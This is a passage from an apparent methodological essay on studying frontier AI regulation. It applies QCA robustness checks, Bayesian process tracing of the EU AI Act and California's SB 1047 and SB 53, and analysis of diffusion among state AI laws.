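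In 2011, Axel Marx and Adrian Dușa ran QCA on random data and used the results to set limits on how many conditions a study of a given size can include. Such limits are needed because contradictory rows disappear as conditions are added. If outcomes were assigned at random in the AI table, which has three conditions, only five of 462 arrangements would be free of contradictions. The contradictions in the actual table show that its three conditions cannot fit just any set of outcomes.

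Mkrtchyan and Thiem, in *A Phantom Menace*, reject this line of criticism. They argue that random data can exactly duplicate the data from any real causal structure, so no limit on conditions can separate the two. They also argue that Marx and Dușa's limits force QCA into causal errors. This matters because a researcher who drops a real cause to stay within a limit may credit its effect to something else. Their first argument, however, seems to me to support the critics. If chance can produce the same table as a real cause, researchers need to know how often it would do so, and a permutation test estimates that.

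### Whether knowing the cases prevents mistakes

Defenders of QCA, including Ragin, say that simulations leave out the researcher. Thomann and Maggetti distinguish QCA as a technique, which starts with a finished table of scores, from QCA as an approach, which includes going back to collect more data, redefine concepts or reconsider which cases to include. The simulations test only the technique. Someone who knows the cases well should catch many errors before running the software, and Arel-Bundock agrees that this knowledge is crucial.

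Knowing the cases well is a strong defence against errors in some of the AI scores, but a weaker one where a score depends on a definition. Nobody who has studied California would mistakenly record SB 1047 as a law. A researcher may, however, know exactly what Anthropic and Elon Musk said about the bill and still not know whether to count their statements as a developer's support.

Researchers also tend to check the cases that surprise them more closely. Hug describes a study of union membership in which Ebbinghaus and Visser suspected a measurement error in Italy, which did not fit their explanation, but did not consider one in any country that did. Checking this way can only make the formula look better. For AI regulation, it would mean looking harder for a developer's support in South Korea and the EU, whose rules the formula doesn't explain, but not in Canada, where finding such support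 would contradict the formula. It would be fairer to spend the same effort on every episode and have someone check the scores without knowing what formula they produce.

Fuzzy scores don't solve the problem either, because a coder can still choose the wrong number. Krogslund, Choi and Poertner found that fuzzy-set results were extremely sensitive to small changes in the settings and the choice of conditions. Thiem and colleagues reply that some of those settings were unreasonable, such as consistency thresholds below 0.5, which accept a combination even if most of its cases lack the outcome. That objection is fair for those settings, but Sun and Chen's main result changed when the threshold rose from 0.80 to 0.85, and both are normal choices.

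### Testing the eleven episodes

Stokke, who studied the shaming of fishing nations, recoded a doubtful case to see whether his result held. Hug considers this better than usual practice but not rigorous. Ioana-Elena Oana and Carsten Schneider have since published a fuller protocol. The researcher first varies one decision at a time, such as a calibration threshold, the consistency threshold or the minimum number of cases per row, and records how far it can change before the formula does. The researcher then combines several reasonable alternatives and finds the part of the formula that stays the same across all of them. The researcher also checks which cases the formula starts or stops explaining, because two formulas with nearly the same consistency may explain different countries.

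The table applies the first part of this idea to S, the parsimonious solution for the AI episodes, which means that a leading developer's support is sufficient for adoption. H again stands for a resident developer and M for a large market, and lowercase letters mark their absence. The consistency threshold stays at 0.75 in every row except the first.

| Change | Parsimonious solution |
|---|---|
| Any consistency threshold above 0.5 | S |
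| At least two episodes required in each row | S |
| Britain and Congress left out | S |
| All four contested outcomes reversed together | S |
| New York, Illinois or both given a large market | S |
| Canada counted as hosting a frontier developer | S + h × m |
| Support recorded for SB 1047, Congress or China | h × S or m × S |
| Support recorded for Japan or Britain | H × S + m × S |
| Support recorded for Canada | m × s + H × S, or m × s + M × S |

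The formula is more robust than one might expect from the simulations. It stays the same under every change to the settings in the table, and regardless of whether South Korea's small fines count or whether China is classed as an adopter. Reversing a single outcome would change the formula only if the episode were Canada, New York, Illinois or SB 53, and none of those outcomes is in doubt.

The formula is most sensitive to how developers' support is scored. Changing the 20 contested scores one at a time alters the formula seven times, and six of those changes are to support scores. All six scores belong to episodes that ended without a rule or are still open, and changing any of them to 1 creates an episode in which a developer's support did not lead to a law. The last row of the table shows how misleading one such error can be. If a leading developer had backed Canada's bill, QCA would lead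 to the conclusion that a small market *without* a developer's support was sufficient for adoption, based on South Korea alone.

If each of the seven scores had an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all seven were right would be 0.9^7, or 48 per cent. The formula would therefore probably rest on at least one wrong score. Searching what leading developers told legislators in Canada and Japan, where no endorsement is known, would test the formula better than running the software again.

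## How process tracing tests causes within one case

The table of eleven episodes shows that California enacted a frontier AI safety rule when a leading developer backed the bill, and did not when none did. It cannot show whether the backing mattered to the governor, which is a question for process tracing. According to *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014), users of the method had not fully spelled out its logic until recently.

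Suppose that a government drops a requirement for outside audits from an AI bill. The researcher first writes down rival explanations, such as that a company lobbied against the audits or that officials realised the country had too few auditors. The researcher then works out what each explanation predicts about the order of events, the documents and people's motives. If lobbying was the cause, the company should have asked for the change before officials made it, and those officials should have had some reason to want its goodwill. If the shortage was the cause, someone in the ministry should have counted the auditors or complained about having to find them. The researcher looks at the evidence only after making these predictions, because someone who reads the documents first can make almost any of them fit a favourite explanation.

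### The four tests

Evidence ranges from nearly decisive to barely informative. Process tracers usually distinguish four tests, which Collier set out in their standard form. The tests differ in how probable the evidence is if the explanation is true and how probable it is if the rival explanation is true.

A **straw in the wind** is evidence that is slightly more probable under one explanation than under the other. For example, the company's lobbyist might have met the minister a month before the change. This fits the lobbying explanation, but large companies meet ministers regularly.

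A **hoop test** looks for something that should be there if the explanation is true. If lobbying explains why officials dropped audits, the company must have opposed audits before then. The lobbying explanation is much weaker if it didn't. Evidence that the company opposed them adds only a little support, because companies oppose many things that governments drop for other reasons.

A **smoking gun** is evidence that would be very unlikely to exist if the explanation were false, such as a new clause that repeats a paragraph from the company's position paper, including its typing error. Not finding one only slightly weakens the explanation, because most successful lobbyists don't leave such traces.

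A **doubly decisive** test combines the last two. The ministry's complete drafting file, with a comment explaining every deletion, would confirm one explanation and eliminate the other. Such evidence is rarely available, according to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods.

The probabilities in this table are invented but typical of each test. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result under the explanation divided by its probability under the rival.

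| Test | Probability of the evidence if the explanation is true | Probability if the rival is true | Likelihood ratio if found | Likelihood ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.71 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 47.5 | 0.05 |

No sharp boundaries separate the tests. If a company might well have opposed audits without saying so in writing, searching for an early written objection is only a straw-in-the-wind test.

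### Updating the odds

The ratios are useful because of a rule that follows from Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds compare the probability of the explanation with that of its rival before the researcher sees the evidence, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. If the two explanations were equally probable at first, the smoking gun in the table would raise the odds to 15 to 1, or a probability of 94 per cent. The straw in the wind would raise them only to 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent. A sceptic who started at odds of 1 to 9 would move to 15 to 9 after the smoking gun, or about 63 per cent.

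To combine several pieces of evidence, the researcher multiplies their ratios, but each ratio has to take the earlier evidence into account. If two newspapers quote the same official, they provide one piece of evidence, and counting its ratio twice would exaggerate its strength.

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, see Bayesian probability as a possible bridge between qualitative and quantitative research. They also consider it a better foundation for process tracing than the four tests. In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis in Qualitative Case Research* (2017), they demonstrate the method by redoing the analysis in Fairfield's earlier study of how unequal democracies tax their economic elites, replacing the tests with explicit probabilities. They describe the exercise as the first of its kind.

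### Did ChatGPT cause the EU's duties on general-purpose models?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and many people date the EU's rules on general-purpose models from that event. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the AI Act, blames the release for a section that legislators added in a hurry. Uuk (2026) disagrees in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. He works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that had warned in August 2021 that the proposal did not address general-purpose AI. He thinks ChatGPT only made the problem impossible for politicians to ignore. Both men took part in the process, so the dated drafts are a better place to start than their accounts.

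The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated uses of AI. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the rotating presidency of the Council, proposed exempting general-purpose systems from the Act unless someone put them to a regulated use (Open Future, *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope*, 2021). Uuk calls this proposed exemption the earliest hint that such systems might need their own treatment.

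After France took over the presidency, it reversed this in May 2022 in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022). Any general-purpose system that might be put to a high-risk use would have to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation and accuracy. Small and medium-sized companies would be exempt, as would any provider that in good faith ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions.

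By September 2022 the Czech presidency had softened the French text. Under the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the requirements would no longer apply directly, and the Commission would decide how to apply them after an impact assessment. Another Council note under the same title (2022) records that the member states' ambassadors unanimously agreed on the text on 18 November, twelve days before ChatGPT came out. Ministers adopted it on 6 December, according to the Council's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022).

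Ministers voted on the Council's proposal in December, just after the launch of ChatGPT, but the text they voted on predates the launch. Anyone who knows only the December date will get this order wrong. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, a campaign group's investigation of lobbying on the Act, places the proposal just after the launch, which is true only of the vote.

The European Parliament had debated general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022. In March 2023 its two lead negotiators proposed classifying systems that write complex texts without human oversight, such as ChatGPT, as high-risk. Parliament dropped this idea but placed duties directly on the providers of foundation models, its name for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* called these duties perhaps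 the most significant change from earlier drafts. Parliament passed the text in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", at first without sanctions (Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023). The Spanish Council presidency offered a compromise on 28 November. A Council of the EU note to governments described the compromise as containing "only very limited obligations" (*Proposal for a Regulation*, 2023). The compromise presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 operations.

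Eight days later, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) lowered that figure to 10^25. It also added adversarial testing for models with systemic risk, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Providers of other models no longer had to evaluate them. The negotiators reached a political agreement that month.

### Existence and strength

The question of whether ChatGPT caused the duties has two parts. Without its release, would the Act have placed any binding duties on providers of general-purpose AI? And would it have had separate, stricter duties for the most capable models? For each part, the two explanations are that ChatGPT was needed and that it was not. The probabilities below are illustrative, and another researcher would choose somewhat different ones.

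| Question | Evidence | Probability if ChatGPT was needed | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Slovenia proposes an exemption, November 2021 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Existence | Ambassadors unanimously agree on duties, 18 November 2022 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 |
| Existence | Parliament debates the subject from summer 2022 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Existence | Three large states oppose binding norms, November 2023 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.67 |
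| Strength | No draft before the release has stricter duties for the most capable models | 0.95 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Strength | The Council defers the duties, September 2022 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Strength | Parliament writes direct duties for foundation models, June 2023 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |

The ambassadors' agreement matters most for explaining why the duties exist. If governments accepted the duties only because of ChatGPT, it would be surprising for all 27 to have agreed to them before its release. It would still be possible, because they had left the details to a later decision and might never have put the duties into effect. The French text of May 2022 has no separate row in the table because the November agreement grew out of it, and counting both would count much of the same political will twice. The table also leaves out the December 2023 agreement because it is the outcome to be explained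 and so cannot be evidence for its own cause.

The four ratios for existence multiply to about 0.16, so a reader who starts from even odds ends with a 14 per cent probability that ChatGPT was needed. A reader who starts by thinking it three times as probable as not ends at 32 per cent. The answer would return to even odds only if the ambassadors' agreement were 80 per cent as probable in a world where the duties depended on ChatGPT as in one where they did not, which is hard to believe.

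For the claim that ChatGPT led to stricter duties, the ratios multiply to about 19, which gives a probability of 95 per cent when starting from even odds. That is probably too high, because the first two pieces of evidence overlap, but halving all three ratios still gives 70 per cent. Most likely, the EU would have regulated general-purpose AI in some form anyway, and ChatGPT led to the stricter duties for the most capable models.

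"ChatGPT" here has to include everything its release set off, such as the rush of competing chatbots and the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. A similar product released by another company a few months later might have had much the same effect. The duties also did not become stricter in every respect, since the French draft would have put heavier requirements on many ordinary models than the final Act does.

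ChatGPT's release also helped create the opposition. The French developer Mistral raised €105 million in mid-2023, when it was four weeks old. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, France then objected that the proposed duties were too strict for a country hoping to build its own AI industry. The release may therefore have led Parliament to seek stricter duties while giving two of the largest governments a reason to hold out for weaker ones.

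### Studies of the negotiations

In *通用人工智能监管决策研究*, a bachelor's thesis at Peking University, Wang Zijian (王, 2025) traces the same negotiations to explain why the duties became weaker. EU legislators seemed unmoved by lobbying from Google and Microsoft until June 2023 but had made large concessions by December. Wang argues that smaller European companies, above all Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, won these concessions because they had better access to their own governments than the American companies had, their technical information seemed more credible, and they shared the EU's wish for technological independence. The thesis divides the period from June 2022 to December 2023 into three phases and compares the explanations with drafts, position papers and lobbying records.

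The timing fits the last phase, since Mistral was founded in May 2023 and the three governments published their objections in November. There is also good evidence of access. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was a co-founding adviser to Mistral and helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies criticized the planned rules.

The drafts fit less well with the claim that legislators had stood firm until then. The Council deferred the duties in September 2022, eight months before Mistral existed. Parliament dropped the idea of treating all general-purpose AI as high-risk in the spring of 2023, after a month in which its members reported 67 meetings with outside groups about AI. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes that retreat to the large American companies. It also found that Google and Microsoft were still asking for narrower duties in the autumn, so the concessions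 are consistent with American lobbying as well as European.

A demand that only the European companies made, and that later appeared in the Act, would help separate the two explanations. The exemption for open-source models does little to separate them, because both Mistral and Meta released models openly.

The thesis also understates the final result. It describes an Act that merely encourages self-regulation for all but a few models, although most other providers also have binding duties on documentation and copyright. The rules for the most capable models also became stricter between 28 November and 6 December, after France, Germany and Italy had objected. Genna (2024), in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, points out that four member states can be enough to block a decision in the Council. The three governments were one short. Some governments disliked the December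 compromise enough to discuss reopening it, but the ambassadors approved it on 2 February 2024.

*Negotiating the EU AI Act* (Haziyev, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, examines why France and Germany wanted different things from the Act. It attributes France's push for innovation to a centralised state and a desire for strategic autonomy, and Germany's caution to federalism, a coordinated market economy and a public debate centred on ethics. It finds that their disputes over general-purpose AI and biometric safeguards led to the Act's tiers of duties. The thesis compares texts and statements qualitatively and does not use process tracing. Long-standing national differences also don't easily explain why the two governments signed the same paper in November 2023, though they may explain why each had its own reasons for signing.

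Two other studies trace the EU's policies over a longer period or on a different subject. As Wang Zijian summarises them, Ronit Justo-Hanani followed the EU's digital reforms from 2017 and found that competing interests, EU institutions and domestic preferences shaped them together. She published her study in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so it shows that the EU was already moving towards AI regulation without it. Francesca Palmiotto followed the protection of fundamental rights through the drafts of the AI Act and found that it rose and fell, and that the final text protected those rights less well than people had expected.

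### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53

The two California bills differed in content, developers' support and the expert advice available to Governor Newsom. His objection that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models fails a hoop test as an explanation for his veto, because he later signed SB 53, which has the same limitation. Either the objection was not decisive or he changed his mind within a year.

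In his veto message, Newsom also objected to applying stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. This objection fits the difference in content between the two bills much better, since SB 53 left out the shutdown and liability provisions of SB 1047.

A clear sequence of events connects expert advice to the content of SB 53. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that a group of outside experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, would advise on new rules. The group published its final report in June 2025, when SB 53 still dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, Senator Wiener added duties on transparency and incident reporting and said he had based them on the report. This is close to smoking-gun evidence that the report influenced the bill.

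The report's influence on the governor is less certain. His office credited it when he signed the bill, but any governor would like to be seen following advice he had commissioned. The report may simply have made it embarrassing for him to veto a bill based on his own experts' recommendations.

The evidence that developer support led Newsom to sign SB 53 is the weakest. Anthropic endorsed the bill before the final vote, so the timing is consistent with influence. But Anthropic might well have endorsed such a mild bill whether or not its opinion mattered to Newsom. If the probability of an endorsement were 0.9 if it swayed him and 0.6 if it did not, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, which is only weak, "straw-in-the-wind" evidence. OpenAI opposed the bill, and he signed it anyway. No public document shows him giving weight to either company's view.

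A change in federal politics is another possible explanation. In September 2024, a governor could still hope for federal rules on frontier AI. A year later, President Trump was in office and Republicans in Congress had tried to stop the states from making their own rules. Newsom may have wanted to make up for the lack of federal rules, or to be seen opposing the president.

On this evidence, milder duties best explain the different decisions, and the expert report best explains the form those duties took. This weakens the case for treating a developer's support as a cause in the comparison of eleven episodes. Newsom's dislike of strict duties did not last, though, as his November 2026 proposals show.

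### Secrecy, testimony and subjective probabilities

The last stage of EU lawmaking is a series of closed talks, called trilogues, between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory learned some details of these talks through freedom of information requests to the Swedish government. One document showed that Microsoft had adapted its position to a new tiered approach by 13 October 2023, four days before the press reported the approach. The law that gives the public access to the Commission's meeting records does not cover records of individual legislators' meetings.

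The more records are kept secret, the less a researcher can conclude from finding nothing. Suppose the probability that a note of a decisive meeting exists is 0.9 if lobbying worked and 0.1 if it did not. If all such notes were public, failing to find one would give a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, which counts strongly against the lobbying explanation. If only one note in ten ever becomes public, the ratio is 0.91/0.99, or 0.92, and finding nothing barely counts against it.

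Participants can fill some of the gaps, but they have their own interests. Uuk's institute campaigned for the rules on general-purpose AI, so he has a reason to say that it saw the problem early. Mazzini, according to Silicon Continent, now doubts whether AI technology should be regulated at all, and it suits him to blame outside events for the parts of the law he dislikes. Each would probably say these things whether or not they were true, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The documents confirm part of both accounts. The Council was about a week from finishing its text when ChatGPT appeared, as Mazzini says, but that text already had a title on general-purpose AI, so the later section was not the first.

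The choice of probabilities is the most disputed part of the Bayesian approach. The political scientist Sherry Zaks argues that the method in its current form introduces more bias than it corrects. She objects, among other things, that it requires mutually exclusive explanations, while scholars often want to say only that another cause also mattered. Defenders reply that "this matters too" is too vague to test and that the requirement forces researchers to say what they mean.

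The two sides have argued over an invented murder with two suspects, Adam and Bertrand. Either Adam acted alone, Bertrand acted alone, or Bertrand lured the victim to the scene and Adam did the killing. Joint guilt is therefore a separate explanation. If a witness saw Adam's car nearby, it is less likely that Bertrand acted alone, but the sighting does little to show whether Adam had help.

The defenders are right about this objection. The claim that "the Act would have had no such duties without ChatGPT" could turn out to be false, whereas "ChatGPT mattered" fits almost any set of drafts. Zaks's broader worry about bias is harder to answer. Anyone who now assigns a probability to the ambassadors' agreement already knows that it happened and how the negotiations ended, and may choose numbers that lead to the answer they prefer. Publishing the numbers doesn't prevent this, but it lets a critic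 replace them and see whether the conclusion changes. Having several people set the probabilities separately, before they see the documents, would be better still.

Even a convincing result from process tracing applies to only one case. ChatGPT had a large effect in Brussels partly because legislators were already working on a bill when it arrived. Canada also had a bill open, but it died, and Britain had none. A British minister cannot predict from the EU drafts what a similar shock would do in London, but the drafts do give a reason to check whether officials already have a text they could strengthen.

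## Jurisdictions that copy one another and regulate the same companies

New York's final AI law repeats whole passages of California's, and lawmakers in Illinois worked from both. The table of eleven episodes nevertheless counts the three states as separate tests of whether a developer's support leads to a law. They are the only episodes with such support, so all the evidence for the formula comes from states that influenced one another.

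Social scientists call this Galton's problem. In 1889 the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared the customs of many societies, and Francis Galton asked how far those societies were independent. If some had taken a custom from a common source, he said, they were "duplicates of the same original". Przeworski and Teune wrote in 1970 that if diffusion explains the similarity within a group, "there is only one independent observation" (both quoted in Gilardi 2012, *Interdependence*).

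A wave of similar laws does not prove diffusion, in which one government's choice influences another's. Starke (2013), in *Qualitative methods for the study of policy diffusion*, gives two other explanations. Each government may have acted for its own domestic reasons, or all of them may have reacted to a common shock. For AI laws, the release of ChatGPT could be such a shock. Starke names Ragin's 2008 book on QCA among the works on method that ignore the problem. Statistical studies often neglect diffusion too. *Globalization as 'Galton's Problem'* (2006) says that most cross-national research on globalisation and domestic policy pays too little attention to it.

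Influence can also make cases differ, because governments learn from bad examples. Senator Wiener wrote SB 53 knowing why Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, so even the two California bills are not independent cases.

### What each state took from the others

The clearest evidence of copying comes from New York. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) finds that New York's RAISE Act often copies California's SB 53 directly. The two laws share most of their legislative findings and many key definitions, including those of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. The governor's opening offer went further and would have replaced the whole RAISE Act with a near-verbatim version of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

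| Provision | California, SB 53 | New York, June 2025 bill | New York, final law | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a large developer | $500 million revenue | $100 million spent on compute | $500 million revenue | $500 million revenue |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
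| Ban on releasing dangerous models | No | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audit | No | Yes | No | Yearly, from 2028 |

The revenue test is especially good evidence of copying because the figure is arbitrary. Nothing about New York's economy would lead its legislators to choose $500 million independently, and their bill had originally used a different measure. Starke gives an even better example of such smoking-gun evidence, from a study by Sharman in which policymakers copied foreign laws along with their mistakes.

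Illinois seems to have drawn on both California and New York. It shares their definitions and thresholds, but its reporting deadline and fines match New York's rather than California's. Its audit requirement resembles one that New York passed and then dropped.

California's own sources are harder to establish. SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, and Ziosi and her co-authors trace its "trust but verify" approach to the expert report that Newsom commissioned. SB 1047 may also have influenced New York before SB 53 did. Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B* notes that people often describe the RAISE Act as SB 1047's successor, and both bills used a figure of $100 million in compute.

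The link from Europe to California is weaker. According to University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, the EU's Code of Practice came out on 10 July 2025. Wiener added transparency and incident reporting to SB 53 the same month, but he credited the California report, so the matching dates are only weak evidence of European influence. California could still borrow from other jurisdictions later. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains that a state department can recommend changes to the law's definitions to align them with international standards.

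The threat of federal override put pressure on all the states at once. Something similar happened with enterprise zones, which offer tax and regulatory relief in poor inner-city areas. As Starke recounts, Karen Mossberger found that state adoptions usually peaked when a federal law on the subject looked most likely. Judging by the dates alone, one could have mistaken the states' shared response to the prospect of a federal law for copying.

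Pressure from companies explains Hochul's rewrite of the New York bill better than influence from Washington does, since AI firms had been urging the state to follow SB 53. The timing does fit an influence from Washington. Hochul sent her rewrite to the legislature in December 2025, while President Trump's order against state AI laws was pending, and signed the bill a week after he issued the order. Uniform state laws also weaken the argument that companies face a patchwork of rules. But Phillips-Robins and Singer report that a leaked draft of the order had named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, so copying its text would have been an odd way to protect New York's law from the order.

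Copying also affects company support, the condition that is supposed to explain adoption. In April 2026 an OpenAI representative told an Illinois Senate committee that Illinois, California and New York could lead by "advancing aligned frameworks", according to Dougherty. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the company calls this "reverse federalism". OpenAI therefore supported the Illinois bill at least partly because two other states already had similar laws. A table that scores its support as a separate fact about Illinois leaves out the influence of those laws.

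### How much three linked cases are worth

Statisticians have a simple formula for the information lost when cases resemble one another. Suppose a group contains *n* cases, each with variance *v*, and any two of them have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent cases would have a variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative:

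*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For the three American states, with *r* = 0.8,

*m* = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.8) = 3 / 2.6 ≈ 1.15.

The value of 0.8 is an assumption, because one group of three states is too little data to estimate *r*. The amount of text the laws share does not measure *r*, which is the correlation between their outcomes. With *r* = 0.5 the three laws would count as 1.5 cases, and with *r* = 0.2 as about 2.1.

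More copies add very little evidence because the group's effective size cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 1.25 when *r* is 0.8. If ten more states passed California's text next year, the effective size would rise only from 1.15 to 1.23. We would learn more from one failure in a state where a leading developer had backed the bill.

The formula applies to averages, which QCA does not use, so merging the three states into one episode is a more direct check. The parsimonious solution is still that a developer's support is sufficient, but it now rests on a single case, and requiring at least two cases per row would leave no solution. The merger also makes a chance match more likely. With eleven separate episodes, an irrelevant condition present in three of them had a 6 per cent chance of coinciding with adoption in all three. After the merger, three of the nine episodes ended in a rule and only one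 of the nine had a developer's support, so the chance of a coincidental match is one in three.

Merging the three adoptions into one case probably goes too far, because copying is not automatic. Legislators in Michigan, Massachusetts and Utah also had bills similar to SB 53 before them but had not enacted one by December 2026. The three adoptions provide more evidence than a single case would, but much less than three independent cases would.

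### One safety framework for several laws

The problem is worse when the outcome being studied is developers' behavior. California and New York both require a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a company can write one document for both. If researchers score that document once for each state, the two scores are identical and *r* is 1, so they have only one observation no matter how many states they add.

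It is also unclear which law caused the company to publish its framework. Suppose that either California's law or New York's would have been enough on its own. The usual test of whether a rule caused some conduct is whether the conduct would have happened without that rule. The company would still have published without New York's law because of California's, and vice versa. By this test, neither law caused the publication, even if the company would have published nothing if neither law existed.

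The states can let companies meet some of their state duties by complying with a federal standard. A study might then credit a state with conduct that the federal government caused.

The different start dates only partly help to separate the laws' effects. The EU's duties began on 2 August 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026, so for five months only the EU's applied. But companies could start preparing for California's law when Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, about eight weeks after the EU's duties began, and the bill was already moving through the legislature during those weeks. The year between the start of the EU's duties and the start of its enforcement powers is more useful for a different question, whether developers respond to the duty itself or to the risk of a fine.

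New York and Illinois both introduce a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents on the same day in January 2027. If developers then began to report within three days, after a year of taking up to fifteen, researchers could not tell which state's law caused the change. Only New York requires large developers to disclose their ownership, so researchers could credit it with those filings, but the filings do not make a model safer.

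The Illinois audits are a more promising test of one state's influence because they start a year later and neither of the other states requires them. If a company first hired an auditor in late 2027 and asked for a check of exactly what Illinois law specifies, that would be fairly strong evidence that the law caused the audit. An earlier or broader audit would not be, because it could have another cause. OpenAI, for example, has also agreed to independent audits in its voluntary agreement with the White House.

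Revenue thresholds allow a second kind of comparison. California requires a frontier developer with $510 million in revenue to publish a framework, but not one with $490 million. If the two are otherwise alike, a difference in what they publish may be due to the law. However, so few companies train frontier models that there may be none close to the threshold, and a company just below it may prepare early because it expects to cross it. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) points to a better comparison group, developers that raise billions from investors but have little revenue. New York's original test, which was based on computing cost, would have covered them. They may be as capable as the companies above the threshold, though they too may have published a framework to satisfy the EU.

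A product that a company releases late or withholds in one market should be the most visible sign of a local rule, but products can be missing for other reasons. In June 2026, for example, Europeans lost access to two Anthropic models because the US government used export controls to block non-US citizens, not because of the AI Act. New York's original ban on releasing dangerous models might have produced clearer cases. Without it, developers have little reason to treat New York differently from the rest of the country.

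### Scores that change within a year

A truth table records cases as of a particular date, and here the date affects how many cases appear to support the result. On 5 December 2025, New York had no frontier AI safety law and its bill had no known support from a leading developer. SB 53 was the only episode with both a law and that support. QCA would have returned the same parsimonious formula as a year later, but with one supporting case instead of three. Anyone who repeated the study in December 2026 might have thought that two new states had confirmed the formula, when both had borrowed from SB 53.

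A jurisdiction without a rule in 2026 may also adopt one in 2027. Researchers have developed several ways to include such changes, but most require more rows in the truth table or the data.

The simplest way to study change over time is to compare two dates. Ragin (2024), in *Research Notes 1*, does this with a company's productivity, but it works equally well for laws. Between December 2025 and December 2026, New York and Illinois gained a rule, the EU, South Korea and California kept theirs, and the other jurisdictions stayed without one. The fourth possible outcome is losing a rule. No jurisdiction has done so yet, but three soon could if Congress overrides the state laws. Ragin recommends analysing each outcome separately and including each condition's starting level and its change over the period, which turns three conditions into six. The method cannot handle more than two dates, so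 it would miss a law that a state repealed and then restored in between.

Other versions of QCA record the order of events. Dușa, in *QCA extensions*, describes the simplest, which adds one column for whether one condition came before another. In his example of 17 attempts to win recognition for a union, the column records whether support from elite allies came before affiliation with a national union. If one or both never happened, the order has no meaning and the column contains a dash. The dashes make it hard to make sensible assumptions about rows with no cases, so only the conservative solution works. Dușa avoids them by using two columns, one for each possible order.

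Temporal QCA goes further and treats every order of the conditions as different. With *k* conditions, this raises the number of possible rows from 2^*k* to *k*! × 2^*k*, where *k*! is the number of ways to order the conditions (Verweij and Vis, 2020, *Three strategies to track configurations over time with Qualitative Comparative Analysis*). Verweij and Vis knew of only one study that had applied temporal QCA to real data.

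| Version of QCA | Possible rows with three conditions | Rows left empty by eleven episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 3 in the present table |
| One added column for order | 16 | At least 5 |
| Every order of the conditions | 48 | At least 37 |
| Starting level and change for each condition | 64 | At least 53 |

Another approach is to enter the same jurisdiction several times instead of adding columns. In *Longitudinal QCA*, Niessen (2023) starts a new entry whenever a condition or the outcome changes, because fixed periods can hide the order of events within them. In his invented example, five cases become 18.

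Splitting cases this way can create false contradictions. If OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 counts as support for the Illinois bill, then Illinois had a developer's support but no law from April to July, and had both from July. In QCA, the same combination would then have opposite outcomes. Niessen's solution is a flexible lag condition, which allows a combination some time to produce its outcome and measures the average delay. He acknowledges that it can hide a missing condition. If a developer backed a British bill and no law followed for two years, a researcher could keep calling this a delay when the real obstacle was a condition left out of the table.

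Splitting cases into stages also brings back Galton's problem. Two entries for Illinois are even more alike than one for Illinois and one for New York, so eighteen entries from five cases provide far fewer than eighteen independent tests. Niessen therefore treats the stages as observations but draws his conclusions about whole cases.

### Treating copying as a condition

Defenders of QCA can reply that diffusion, in which states copy one another, is just another cause, so a researcher can add a condition for whether another American state had already enacted a frontier AI safety rule. Researchers do something similar in statistical studies when they include other governments' decisions, weighted by how closely the governments are connected.

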